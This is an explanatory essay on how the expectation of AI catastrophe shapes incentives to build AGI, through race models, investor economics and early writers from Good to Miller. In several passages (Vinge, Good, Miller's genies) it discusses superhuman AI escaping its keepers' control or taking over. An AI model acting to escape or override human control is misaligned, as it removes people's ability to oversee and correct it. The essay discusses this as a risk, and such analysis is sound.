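# How the Expectation of an AI Catastrophe Changes the Incentives to Build Advanced AI

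## What fear of catastrophe can change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Several companies are trying to build it, and many of the people doing this work, along with some who run the companies, think it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Writers on the subject have asked since the 1960s how expecting such a catastrophe affects the incentive to build. The expectation might weaken the incentive, but someone who fears disaster may also hurry to finish before a less careful rival, or may keep the same pace and spend more on safety. Economists who model the question disagree. In some models, a larger feared disaster slows a race, which is a competition where finishing first is worth much more than finishing second. In others,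 it has no effect or makes the race faster.

In 2023, the heads of three leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. This one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety lists extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Fortune (2023) noted how odd it was that the business leaders at the front of AI development were also cautioning against it. All three kept building AI, and the warnings continued. In November 2026, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI (one that reliably acts as its makers intend) might be beyond human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026).

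Some critics see developers' warnings of catastrophe as salesmanship, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that people have accused his company of hype and of courting regulation for its own benefit. Insincerity would explain why developers who give these warnings keep building, but the wrong incentives could also explain it. A developer can believe every word of the 2023 statement and still find that building is its best option, depending on who bears the loss and what others will do if it holds back.

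### Four decisions

Fear of catastrophe can affect whether a developer enters the field, how fast it goes, how much it spends on safety, and which agreements it accepts. A developer may well answer these questions differently, and much of the confusion about "racing" and "slowing down" comes from treating them as one question.

The puzzle seems to be about the decision to enter the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking himself, long before he founded Anthropic, whether he should work on AI at all. His answer relied on the view that the risk of disaster depends on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He argues that *how* to build AI therefore matters as well as *whether* to build it. On this view, fear stops a developer from entering only if no way of building AI looks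 safe enough. Amodei accepts that condition. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (WPXI, 2026), an Associated Press report, he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

A developer that has entered the race must still choose a speed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh represent this speed as a number between zero (pausing) and one (racing at full speed), which a firm can change at any moment. Anthropic, for example, decided to delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei called six weeks substantial in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay is weak evidence about Anthropic's overall speed. WPXI's report on the delay also cites an estimate by METR,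 a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A sceptical newsletter article, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date.

Spending on safety can slow AI development because, in practice, the same scarce engineers do both kinds of work. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from teams that train and run its models to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, according to Mynavi News in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, Brockman said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* (2026). Anthropic warned in its prospectus for investors, which Tech Trenches quotes, that safety measures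 "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

A developer that refuses to slow down alone may still welcome an agreement or rule that slows everyone. Anthropic, for example, is trying out a 14-day wait on its own before it uses a new frontier model in research to make the next generation more capable, Mynavi News reports, while Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Others who share the fear would accept a much greater slowdown. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown with China. Lifland would resume only if those talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

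### A lone developer who bears the whole loss

The simplest case has one developer, no rivals, and a disaster whose entire cost falls on the developer. Let *p* be the probability that the AI works safely, *V* the value of the prize if it does, and *D* the loss if it does not. A developer who cares only about the average outcome should deploy when

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* > 0,

that is, when *pV* exceeds (1 − *p*)*D*. The economist Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses the same comparison, with an added term for the cost of investment, to define what he calls the survival threshold: the smallest prize that would justify deployment to someone who counted the danger and ignored the competition.

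With a prize *V* of 100 and a loss *D* of 1,000, a success probability *p* of 0.80 gives an expected value of 80 − 200 = −120, so the developer should hold back even though success is four times as likely as failure. At *p* = 0.95 the expected value is 95 − 50 = +45. The break-even probability is *D*/(*V* + *D*), here 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91, so the developer would tolerate a risk of up to about 9 per cent. If the loss were ten times as large, the tolerable risk would fall to about 1 per cent. As *D* grows without limit, the required *p* approaches 1.

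In this calculation, fear of catastrophe also makes safety spending more valuable. Raising *p* by one percentage point gains one hundredth of the prize and avoids one hundredth of the loss, for a total of 11 units in the example. If the loss is 10,000 units, the same increase is worth 101 units, more than the whole prize.

Whether fear also slows the developer depends on how much waiting improves the chance of success. Tan assumes that this chance is *p* = 1 − e^(−*λt*), where *t* is the time spent on safety research before deployment and *λ* (lambda) measures how quickly researchers learn to make AI safe. Each additional year therefore helps less than the one before. If *λ* is 0.5 per year, a figure chosen only for illustration, *p* reaches 0.80 after 3.2 years, the break-even level after 4.8 and 0.95 after 6.0.

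Breaking even is not a reason to deploy, since another year would make the gamble better still. Something has to make delay costly, or the developer would wait for ever. Tan leaves the best date to later research, but a simple version is easy to work out. Suppose the developer discounts future outcomes at a rate *r* of 5 per cent a year. The best moment comes when the remaining risk has fallen to

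1 − *p* = [*V*/(*V* + *D*)] × [*r*/(*r* + *λ*)].

The first bracket is the break-even risk. The second is a fraction below one, which shrinks as the developer becomes more patient or as safety research becomes more productive. With the numbers above, the developer waits until the risk falls to about 0.8 per cent, far below the break-even risk of 9 per cent.

| Loss *D* (prize *V* = 100) | Break-even *p* | Years until break-even | Best date to deploy, in years |
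|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 9.2 | 14.0 |

As common intuition suggests, the worse the disaster a lone developer fears, the longer it waits and the more it will spend on safety in the meantime. This result rests on four assumptions: the developer bears the loss, it has no rivals, waiting makes AI safer, and everyone agrees on the odds of disaster. Later models drop one or more of these assumptions.

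### Who bears the loss

A company cannot lose more than it has. If the world loses 1,000 in the disaster but the company's owners count only 50 of it, their break-even probability falls from 0.91 to one third. At *p* = 0.80, a gamble worth −120 when the whole loss is counted looks to them like a gain of 70. Economists call the 950 they ignore an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster matters to firms only because it ends their own profits. The paper adds that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they also counted some of society's losses.

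An actor that fully counts its own destruction may still ignore everyone else's. The usual benchmark is a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who adds up all gains and losses. Tan considers two actors who would each lose *D*, so the planner counts the loss twice. With a prize of 100 and a loss of 1,000 each, the planner expects a net gain only if *p* is above 0.95, while a single actor expects one above 0.91. At *p* = 0.93, the actor expects a gain of 23 and the planner a loss of 47. However much an actor fears for itself, it may therefore still take risks that the planner would reject.

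### What happens if someone else builds

The total risk is the chance that a catastrophe happens. The marginal risk is the part of that chance that one actor's choice changes. For a lone developer the two are the same, because nobody builds if it stays out. Suppose instead that a rival is about to deploy a system with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that the first system deployed determines the outcome. A developer whose own system carries the same risk leaves the total unchanged by going first, so its marginal risk is zero. If the rival is less careful and would run a 30 per cent risk, going first lowers the total by ten percentage points. If the rival would have used the time without competition to cut its risk to 10 per cent, going first raises the total by ten points.

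People who agree that AI is dangerous can therefore disagree about whether adding a careful company raises or lowers the danger. Amodei's case for Anthropic is a "race to the top", in which a responsible company sets an example that others copy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example also draws others into racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if the safety standards at "the top" are inadequate. Both effects are plausible, but it is hard to measure which is larger because nobody can observe the industry as it would have been without Anthropic. The distance between competitors also matters. Tan notes that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival was far from deployment, the leader could go back to the lone developer's calculation.

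When rivals respond to one another, the best choice for each can depend on what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing only its own, and it can be bad for everyone in it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer joint restraint to a race. An agreement to hold back therefore has to change the payoffs, for instance through penalties, because each developer would break it even if confident that the other would comply. In a coordination game, each side does best by matching the other's choice, so an agreement can work if each developer is confident that the other will hold back.

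### What waiting buys

The results in the table above depend heavily on the learning rate *λ*, and nobody knows its value. Amodei's view of a pause has changed with how much he thinks researchers could learn during one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he says that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world could teach researchers little about those dangers. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years. On Tan's curve, cutting the risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent takes about 1.4 years if *λ* is 1 and about 7 years if it is 0.2, so two people with the same fear and the same stakes could want very different delays. If *λ* is zero, waiting does not reduce the risk, so a lone developer with poor odds should never deploy, and fear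 affects whether developers enter but not how fast they move.

The risk of catastrophe can also build up over time, rather than arise only at the moment of deployment. Fudenberg and Koh use a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. A constant hazard of 2 per cent a year adds up to a risk of about 18 per cent over ten years. In their model the hazard is zero as long as the most capable AI stays at or below a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety work advances. Above the threshold the hazard is positive, and it remains so during a pause until safety catches up. If the leading firm is ahead of the threshold by the progress it makes in one year of racing, and safety advances at half that speed, a pause must last two years for safety to catch up. At a hazard of 2 per cent a year, that pause carries a risk of about 4 per cent, which the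 firm would have avoided by stopping at or below the threshold.

### Whose odds

The analysis so far assumes that *p* is common knowledge. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (2026) reported that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 because he put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. A month earlier, the company had raised its rating of the risk of its own models going out of control from "very low" to "low". Both are judgements rather than measurements, and the first is about AI in general while the second is about particular models. Disagreement on this scale is enough to reverse a decision. With a prize of 100 and a loss of 1,000, a developer who believes the risk is 10 per cent expects to lose 10 by deploying, while one who believes it is 5 per cent expects to gain 45. If any developer can deploy without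 the others' consent, the one with the lowest estimate of the risk decides for all of them.

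## Early writers on whether danger would stop development, 1965–2011

I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on German codes in the Second World War, thought danger was a reason to hurry. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", meaning a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could build a better successor, which could do the same. Good called the resulting rapid rise in AI capability an intelligence explosion. He added that the machine would be the last invention humanity needed only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote Good often leave out this condition, as the film-maker James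 Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

Barrat thinks Good had the nuclear arms race, pollution and war in mind, problems that people seemed unable to solve on their own. On that reading, Good was weighing the danger of the machine against these other dangers. Waiting gives researchers time to make the machine safer, but it also leaves humanity exposed for longer to everything else that might destroy it. If those other dangers carry a 1 per cent risk of disaster each year, and a safe machine would end them, then waiting ten years means accepting almost a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If the machine would be 20 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe today, the wait is worthwhile only if it brings that figure below about 11.5 per cent. Good's case for haste therefore depends on the machine removing more danger than it brings.

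I. J. Good was not very worried about rivalry between countries at first. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wrote that there should sooner or later be only one highly intelligent machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed the machines would decide to join together, possibly leading to world government. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he also suggested that people start an association to deal with the dangers.

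In 1998, when Good was 82, the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography. He wrote it in the third person, and it was not read out at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy from Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it Good repeated his sentence of 1965 and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings. These are a few lines in a playful document, not a worked-out argument, but they reverse his view of 1962, when he had expected rivalry to end in a merger. He no longer favoured hurrying, but he did not call for a halt either, because he no longer believed that anyone could stop.

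### Why Vinge thought a ban would fail

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had already made the case about competition at greater length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over technological progress, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might prove technically impossible, but that if it was possible, it would happen even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage to whoever has it, so a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

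Vinge thought competition would also undermine attempts to build the machine safely. Eric Drexler, an early writer on nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), had proposed controlling superhuman machines with physical barriers or strict rules. Vinge answered that a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually find a way to get released. He also argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable, and that competitors would choose an unrestricted one. On this view, fear would change neither the speed of development nor how much capability developers would give up for safety.

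Vinge thought that even if people could not prevent the singularity, they might start it in a better or worse way, as with an avalanche. He recommended more work on "intelligence amplification", using computers and networks to make people more intelligent, alongside research on AI. He had hoped to show that this path was clearly safer, but admitted that he could not. One reader of his draft warned that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create a sinister elite.

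Vinge's argument assumes that every step benefits the person who takes it. This is plausible for a long series of useful improvements when nobody knows which will be the dangerous one, but less plausible for a step that everyone recognises as dangerous, because a machine that kills its builder gives the builder no advantage. The argument also changes when he moves from one country's law to a world where all governments fear the machine. If every government banned it, the "someone else" who built it would have to be someone that no government could catch, or a government that cheated. How likely that is depends on how easily people can hide the work, which he did not discuss.

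### Joy's case for giving up research

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, concluded that some research should stop. In an October 1999 talk, *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, he predicted that by 2029 manufacturers could mass-produce computers a million times more powerful than the personal computers of the day. He expanded the talk into an essay for the magazine Wired in April 2000, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He worried most that their products, such as robots or organisms, might copy themselves and spread, which a bomb cannot do. Joy wanted a wide public debate and, as Douglas Dixon reported in *Manifest Technology*, raised the possibility of scientists voluntarily giving up research in these fields.

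Joy's argument assumes that researchers and governments can choose restraint and stick to it. He used the atomic scientists as a warning that a project can acquire a momentum its members never intended, and urged his colleagues to think about the consequences before they began. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as evidence that a country can give up a dangerous technology. That precedent is of limited help because the United States kept its nuclear weapons and biological weapons had no civilian market. A country that gave up advanced AI would lose a commercial technology as well as a military one.

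*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published on Extropy.org within weeks, called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic. Joy and Vinge could agree about how dangerous the technology was and still disagree about what a frightened scientist achieves by resigning. Resignations slow a project that depends on a few rare people, but if someone less worried takes over the work, the project may move just as fast and with less care.

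### From hastening superintelligence to redirecting it

In the same year as Joy's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose was to bring about superintelligence sooner. Yudkowsky's reasoning at the time resembled Good's. He feared that weapons made with nanotechnology would destroy humanity, and he wanted superintelligence to arrive first. He also believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself what was right, so its builders would have to do little else to make it good.

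Yudkowsky soon gave up the belief that superintelligence would be benevolent. In *Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute published in 2001, he treated the design of a machine's goals as a problem that its makers had to solve. By the end of the decade he was one of the best-known people warning about AI, and the institute worked mainly on safety. His fear of nanotechnology had given him a reason to hurry only while he expected superintelligence to be benevolent. After that, danger became a reason to shift effort towards solving the problem of goals before anyone built the machine. Some of the people who later founded AI companies both feared the technology and wanted careful people to build it first.

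In a 2002 paper on human extinction, the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea of redirection into "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Like Vinge, he doubted that anyone could permanently block a technology with large commercial value, but he thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive. He thought it would be better, for example, to have defences against nanotechnological weapons before many countries had the weapons.

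Redirection can still become a reason to hurry, as Bostrom's own 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI shows. He argued that humanity would probably have to face the risk of superintelligence sooner or later, but that a superintelligence that went well could protect people against nanotechnology. Suppose that each technology carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the other danger, the total risk is 20 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 per cent. Bostrom concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence with great care, as soon as possible. But great care takes time, and in the example, going first loses its advantage if haste raises the risk from superintelligence itself to 36 per cent. The case for building superintelligence first therefore depends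 on how much haste increases its risk, which is the same unknown that determines how long a lone developer should wait.

### Motives and arms control

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers asked what might prevent an intelligence explosion that was technically possible. One of his answers was "motivational defeaters", which Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explain as choices to restrict, slow or manage development to reduce the risk. People might not want to build the machines, or might actively prevent others from building them. Chalmers treated danger as a possible reason to stop, but did not predict that it would be enough. He described a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, about whether the American government would try to prevent such machines. Most thought it would not, because preventing them at home would make a foreign power more likely to build them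 first. The outcome depends on whether humanity can decide as a single body, in which case fear may well stop development. Two years later, the economist James Miller examined the motives of a single company and its investors.

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, noted that several writers had called for regulation to slow AI down and allow more time for safety. Believers in the singularity had replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat such rules, sometimes citing the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman set out to show how AI differs from nuclear weapons, and he and Stuart Armstrong developed the differences in their 2011 paper. The differences strengthen the motive for a treaty but make it harder to keep one.

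Shulman and Armstrong argue that a lead of a few months could matter far more in an intelligence explosion than it did with nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and America's four years alone with the bomb did not give it lasting control. But if AI made research a hundred times faster, for example, a country three months behind would face a rival with the equivalent of 25 years' extra progress. The leader might then be able to disarm its nuclear-armed rivals safely. The worse a state thinks it would be to live under such a rival, the more reason it has to hurry.

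Another difference is that a nuclear arsenal is dangerous mainly when someone uses it, whereas an AI might accidentally cause a catastrophe during development. Scientists on the Manhattan Project did consider whether a test could ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable. As Shulman and Armstrong observe, there is therefore little historical evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a larger risk to everyone. They expected that patient, centralised work could very probably avoid an AI disaster. In a race, though, the winner would get most of the benefit while all humanity shared the risk, and the countries most optimistic or careless about the danger would tend to lead.

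A treaty would spare countries this race, but inspectors would find it hard to verify. Nuclear bombs require rare materials and large, recognisable equipment. Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research required only skill and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor people and machines throughout each country. A country that cheated successfully might also become too powerful to punish. They saw one possible solution, in which a country with a decisive lead would use its early AI systems to enforce safety rules on everyone and then proceed slowly. This would require those early systems to be reliable, and it gives each country a reason to race for the lead.

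### What nobody had calculated

Shulman and Armstrong announced a mathematical model of such a race in their 2011 abstract but did not set it out there. The other writers had no mathematical model, so they could explain why a state might want to race or to stop, but not how large a feared disaster had to be before one motive outweighed the other.

A small example shows how much depends on the missing numbers. Two states each choose whether to build or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one builds alone, the risk of disaster is 10 per cent. If both build, haste raises the risk to 15 per cent, and each is equally likely to win. If there is no disaster, the winner gains 100 and the other state loses 100. If there is a disaster, each state loses *D*. The table gives the average result for one state under each choice.

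| Loss *D* | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Build: +40; hold back: 0 | Build: −75; hold back: −140 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1,000 | Build: −10; hold back: 0 | Build: −150; hold back: −190 | Coordination game |
| 2,000 | Build: −110; hold back: 0 | Build: −300; hold back: −290 | Both hold back |

For the same two states with the same motives, the outcome depends on the size of the loss. If the loss is 500, Vinge is right that fear alone will not prevent the race. If it is 1,000, neither state wants to start, but each will build if it expects the other to. If it is 2,000, both states give up the technology without a treaty, as Joy hoped scientists would.

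The last row depends on the extra five points of risk that a second builder adds. If the risk is 10 per cent whether one state builds or two, a state whose rival builds does better by 90 if it builds too, however large *D* becomes. In that case, extreme fear can dissuade a state from starting a race but not from joining one it believes has already begun.

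## Miller's model of the firm and its investors, 2012

In the example of the two states, each state counts the disaster as a loss, but a company's investors may leave it out of their calculations even if they expect it to kill them. The economist James Miller explained why in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, a chapter in the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. He applied basic microeconomics to a firm that might set off an intelligence explosion and found many of the resulting predictions "horrific", though he wrote that he had not gone looking for worst cases.

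Miller assumes that a firm's attempt to build AGI ends in one of three ways. It may be unsuccessful, and its investors lose money. It may achieve riches, meaning a very profitable AGI in a world where money still has value. Or the AI may improve itself so quickly that money loses its value, an outcome Miller calls a foom, a word he took from Yudkowsky. A foom need not be a disaster. Extinction would make old investments worthless, but so would an end to scarcity, new rulers who ignored existing property rights, or growth that made any earlier fortune trivial. According to heise online's *Investments are donations*, OpenAI has similarly advised its investors to think of their investment as a donation, because nobody knows what role money will play after AGI.

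### Why the investor ignores a foom

Miller's typical investor is selfish and small. If a share is worth $20, one person's purchase cannot hold the price above $20 for long, because someone else will sell. By this standard, even Bill Gates would be a small investor if he owned $100 million of IBM stock. Such an investor cannot change the odds of any outcome, and only has to decide whether the firm's stock is a better buy than an alternative such as a government bond. The stock is the better buy if the firm achieves riches and the worse one if the firm fails. After a foom both are worth nothing, so the investor can ignore that outcome.

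Let *u*, *r* and *f* be the probabilities of failure, riches and foom. Let *G* be the amount by which the stock beats the bond after riches, and *L* the amount by which it falls short after failure. The investor should buy the stock when

*rG* > *uL*.

The probability of a foom, *f*, does not appear in this condition, which is equivalent to requiring that *r*/(*r* + *u*), the chance of riches given no foom, be greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). Suppose that 100 invested in the stock returns 300 after riches and nothing after failure, while the same amount in the bond returns 110. Then *G* is 190 and *L* is 110, so the investor needs a conditional chance of riches above 110/300, or about 37 per cent.

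Miller's most striking example concerns a firm that writes thousands of self-improving programs in the hope that one will make money. He compares two research plans, which he calls Path 7 and Path 8:

| | Failure | Riches | Foom | Chance of riches if no foom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50/(0.50 + 0.50) = 0.5 |
| Path 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5 |

The investor is equally willing to buy stock on either path, although Path 8 will almost certainly end in a foom. Zvi Mowshowitz applied the same reasoning to a real company in October 2026, just after Anthropic filed its prospectus for selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he judged the company's stock a far better buy than its bonds and noted that the two would "perform identically" if the company killed everyone.

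The tie reduces how much the choice matters. With the payoffs above, the stock beats the bond by 40 on average on Path 7 and by only 0.80 on Path 8. An investor choosing only between investments would still prefer the stock, but someone who expects a foom could also spend the money now. According to *Miller's Singularity Rising*, a 2012 review by the economist Robin Hanson, Miller's book *Singularity Rising* says that development might slow just before an expected explosion if investors thought that people who had not invested would gain or lose as much as they would. A foom can therefore discourage investment in general without making a dangerous AI company less attractive than other companies.

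### What the firm gains from danger

A small investor also has no financial reason to care what kind of foom a firm might cause. In another of Miller's comparisons, Paths 1 and 2 each have a 98 per cent chance of failure, a 1 per cent chance of riches and a 1 per cent chance of a foom. The foom would create a utopia on Path 1 and kill everyone on Path 2. One person's purchase does not make either foom more likely, and shareholders get no special treatment afterwards, so the two stocks are equally attractive to the investor. If Path 2 is slightly cheaper, the firm will find it easier to raise money for that path.

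One objection is that every investor has some influence, and even a tiny chance of causing billions of years of bliss should outweigh any dividend. Miller replied that an investor who discounts the future at a typical rate might see little difference between fifty years of bliss and an eternity of it. He also noted that many people, himself included, thought donations to the Singularity Institute made a good outcome more likely but still spent money on holidays, sweets and video games. Their behaviour is reasonable evidence about people who can make only a tiny difference, but poor evidence about someone who could change the odds by a percentage point. Miller added that investors who did consider their influence would still ignore its effect on everyone else, so they would put too much money into firms that risked a deadly foom and too little into firms that might bring about a utopia.

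On Paths 3 and 4, the firm has a 98 per cent chance of failure and a 2 per cent chance of producing an AGI, which it can then either control for profit or allow to go foom. Investors will buy the stock only if they expect the firm to choose profit, because neither failure nor a foom rewards them for investing. On Path 3 the foom would create a utopia, which everyone, including the shareholders, would prefer when the time came. The firm therefore cannot credibly promise to choose profit, and no potential gain is large enough to attract investors. On Path 4 the foom would kill everyone, so investors can trust the firm to choose profit. They will buy the stock if 0.02*G* > 0.98*L*, meaning that the gain from riches, *G*, is more than 49 times the loss from failure, *L*.

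Miller concludes that a firm might deliberately make its software incompatible with methods for building friendly AI, which is AI well disposed towards people. An accidental foom would then be more likely to be deadly. In a footnote, he allows that a firm might adopt such methods if they made failure less likely and did not guarantee that a foom would lead to a utopia. This exception could cover a lot of safety work, because an AI that reliably does what its users want is also easier to sell.

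Miller's firm can benefit from the harm it does to others, whereas an ordinary polluter only ignores that harm. Suppose the firm has a 30 per cent chance of riches and a 70 per cent chance of failure. With the payoffs above, its stock falls short of the bond by 20 on average, so nobody buys it. The firm then changes its methods so that a failure is often fatal to humanity, which leaves a 30 per cent chance of ordinary failure and a 40 per cent chance of a foom. The stock now beats the bond by 24 on average, because it does worse than the bond after an ordinary failure but not after a foom. This makes the firm easier to fund, even though its chance of riches is still 30 per cent.

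Miller gave an extreme example of this idea in *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). Miller imagined an entrepreneur who could not persuade investors that his company was likely enough to succeed. The entrepreneur then devised an "evil alternative" plan that had the same chance of riches but would destroy humanity if it failed. He could now truthfully tell investors that no other company's stock was likely to do better than his.

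*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists an argument from critics of AI companies that talk of extinction encourages investment by making AI seem extremely powerful. That argument depends on investors raising their estimate of the possible gains, whereas Miller's explanation of how danger can attract investment doesn't require that estimate to change.

It is hard to think of a real research plan that would turn failures into catastrophes while leaving the chance of riches unchanged. The firm's managers and engineers would also have to accept a plan that might kill them. Miller's result is more plausible in a weaker form, in which small investors have no financial reason to pay for work that makes a deadly foom less likely unless the work also makes the firm more profitable.

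### The conjurers

So far the firm has had no competitors. Miller introduces them with a story about someone who finds a magic book for conjuring genies and has to choose how powerful the genie will be. A genie with too little power will be useless, and one with too much will escape control and destroy mankind. Miller calls the level in between, at which the genie is most likely to obey and provide gold, the slave point. The conjurer knows only how likely each level is to be the slave point.

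For an AI company, the slave point is the level of power at which an AI would be useful yet controllable. It would be low if AGI were easy to build but quickly became uncontrollable, perhaps because many simple self-improving programs would work. It would be high if only a very powerful system could do anything useful, perhaps because human brains depend on a kind of quantum computing.

Just before finishing the spell, the conjurer learns from the book that others are about to summon genies at the same moment, with the same unknown slave point. Miller argues that the conjurer should now choose more power. If the slave point is low, someone else will probably destroy the world anyway, so the conjurer's choice will probably make no difference. The choice matters more if the slave point is high, and then more power is better. The other conjurers reason the same way. As they choose more power,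 they become more likely to destroy the world if the slave point is low, which gives each of them a reason to choose even more.

Some invented numbers show when this happens. Suppose that the slave point is equally likely to be low or high, and that each conjurer can be cautious or bold:

| | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Low slave point | Riches 0.5, useless 0.4, disaster 0.1 | Riches 0.2, useless 0, disaster 0.8 |
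| High slave point | Riches 0.1, useless 0.9, disaster 0 | Riches 0.5, useless 0.5, disaster 0 |

Riches are worth 100 and a useless genie is worth nothing. Unlike the small investor, the conjurer can cause the disaster, and counts it as a loss of 100. On average, each choice then gives the conjurer:

| Rivals | Cautious | Bold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +25 | −5 | Cautious |
| One cautious rival | +18 | −7 | Cautious |
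| One bold rival | −31 | −21 | Bold |
| Ten cautious rivals | −21 | −18 | Bold |

A lone conjurer who is bold loses 100 if the slave point is low and gains 40 if it is high, so caution is better. A bold rival destroys the world in 80 per cent of the cases where the slave point is low. The conjurer's own choice then matters in only the other 20 per cent of those cases, so the expected loss from being bold falls to 20. With only two conjurers, this is a coordination game. With ten or more, being bold is better even if everyone else is cautious, because the others' small risks add up.

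Against one bold rival, caution becomes the conjurer's better choice again once the feared loss exceeds about 243. But if the rival were certain to destroy the world whenever the slave point was low, no loss would be large enough to justify caution, because caution could not prevent the disaster.

This argument works only if the conjurers' disasters are partly correlated. If either all of them caused a disaster or none did, rivals would make no difference, because a rival's disaster matters only when one's own genie has not already caused one. If the disasters were independent, rivals would be just as likely to destroy the world when caution was the better choice as when boldness was, so they would make every choice less valuable without changing which was best.

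Miller first assumes that one conjurer's success takes nothing from another's. He then points out that gold loses value as more of it appears, just as an AGI would earn less if several firms had one. He finds that this has an ambiguous effect. If the world survives, rivals are more likely to have succeeded when the slave point is low, so success is worth most when the slave point is high, which favours more power. But the prize is also smaller on average, which makes it less worth risking the world for.

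Both effects appear in the example if the prize falls to 50 when two conjurers succeed. Sharing the prize encourages boldness against a cautious rival, because it reduces the disadvantage of being bold rather than cautious from 25 to about 22. But it discourages boldness against a bold rival, because it reduces the advantage of being bold from 10 to 6.5.

Military rivalry removes this ambiguity. Miller gives the example of a race between the American and Chinese militaries, in which each would suffer greatly if only the other had a controllable AGI. Suppose a military loses 100 if it ends up with a useless genie while its rival succeeds. Being bold is then worse than being cautious by only about 10 if the rival is cautious, and better by 20.5 if the rival is bold. More power makes a useless genie less likely, and this outweighs the smaller prize if being left behind is bad enough.

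Like Vinge, Miller saw little hope in regulation, noting that governments had failed to agree on binding limits on greenhouse gases. He thought a charity such as the Singularity Institute might do more good by making safe methods cheaper. This fits his account of investors, who care about the cost of a firm's research but not which kind of foom it might cause.

### Hanson's reply, and the asteroid and the mine

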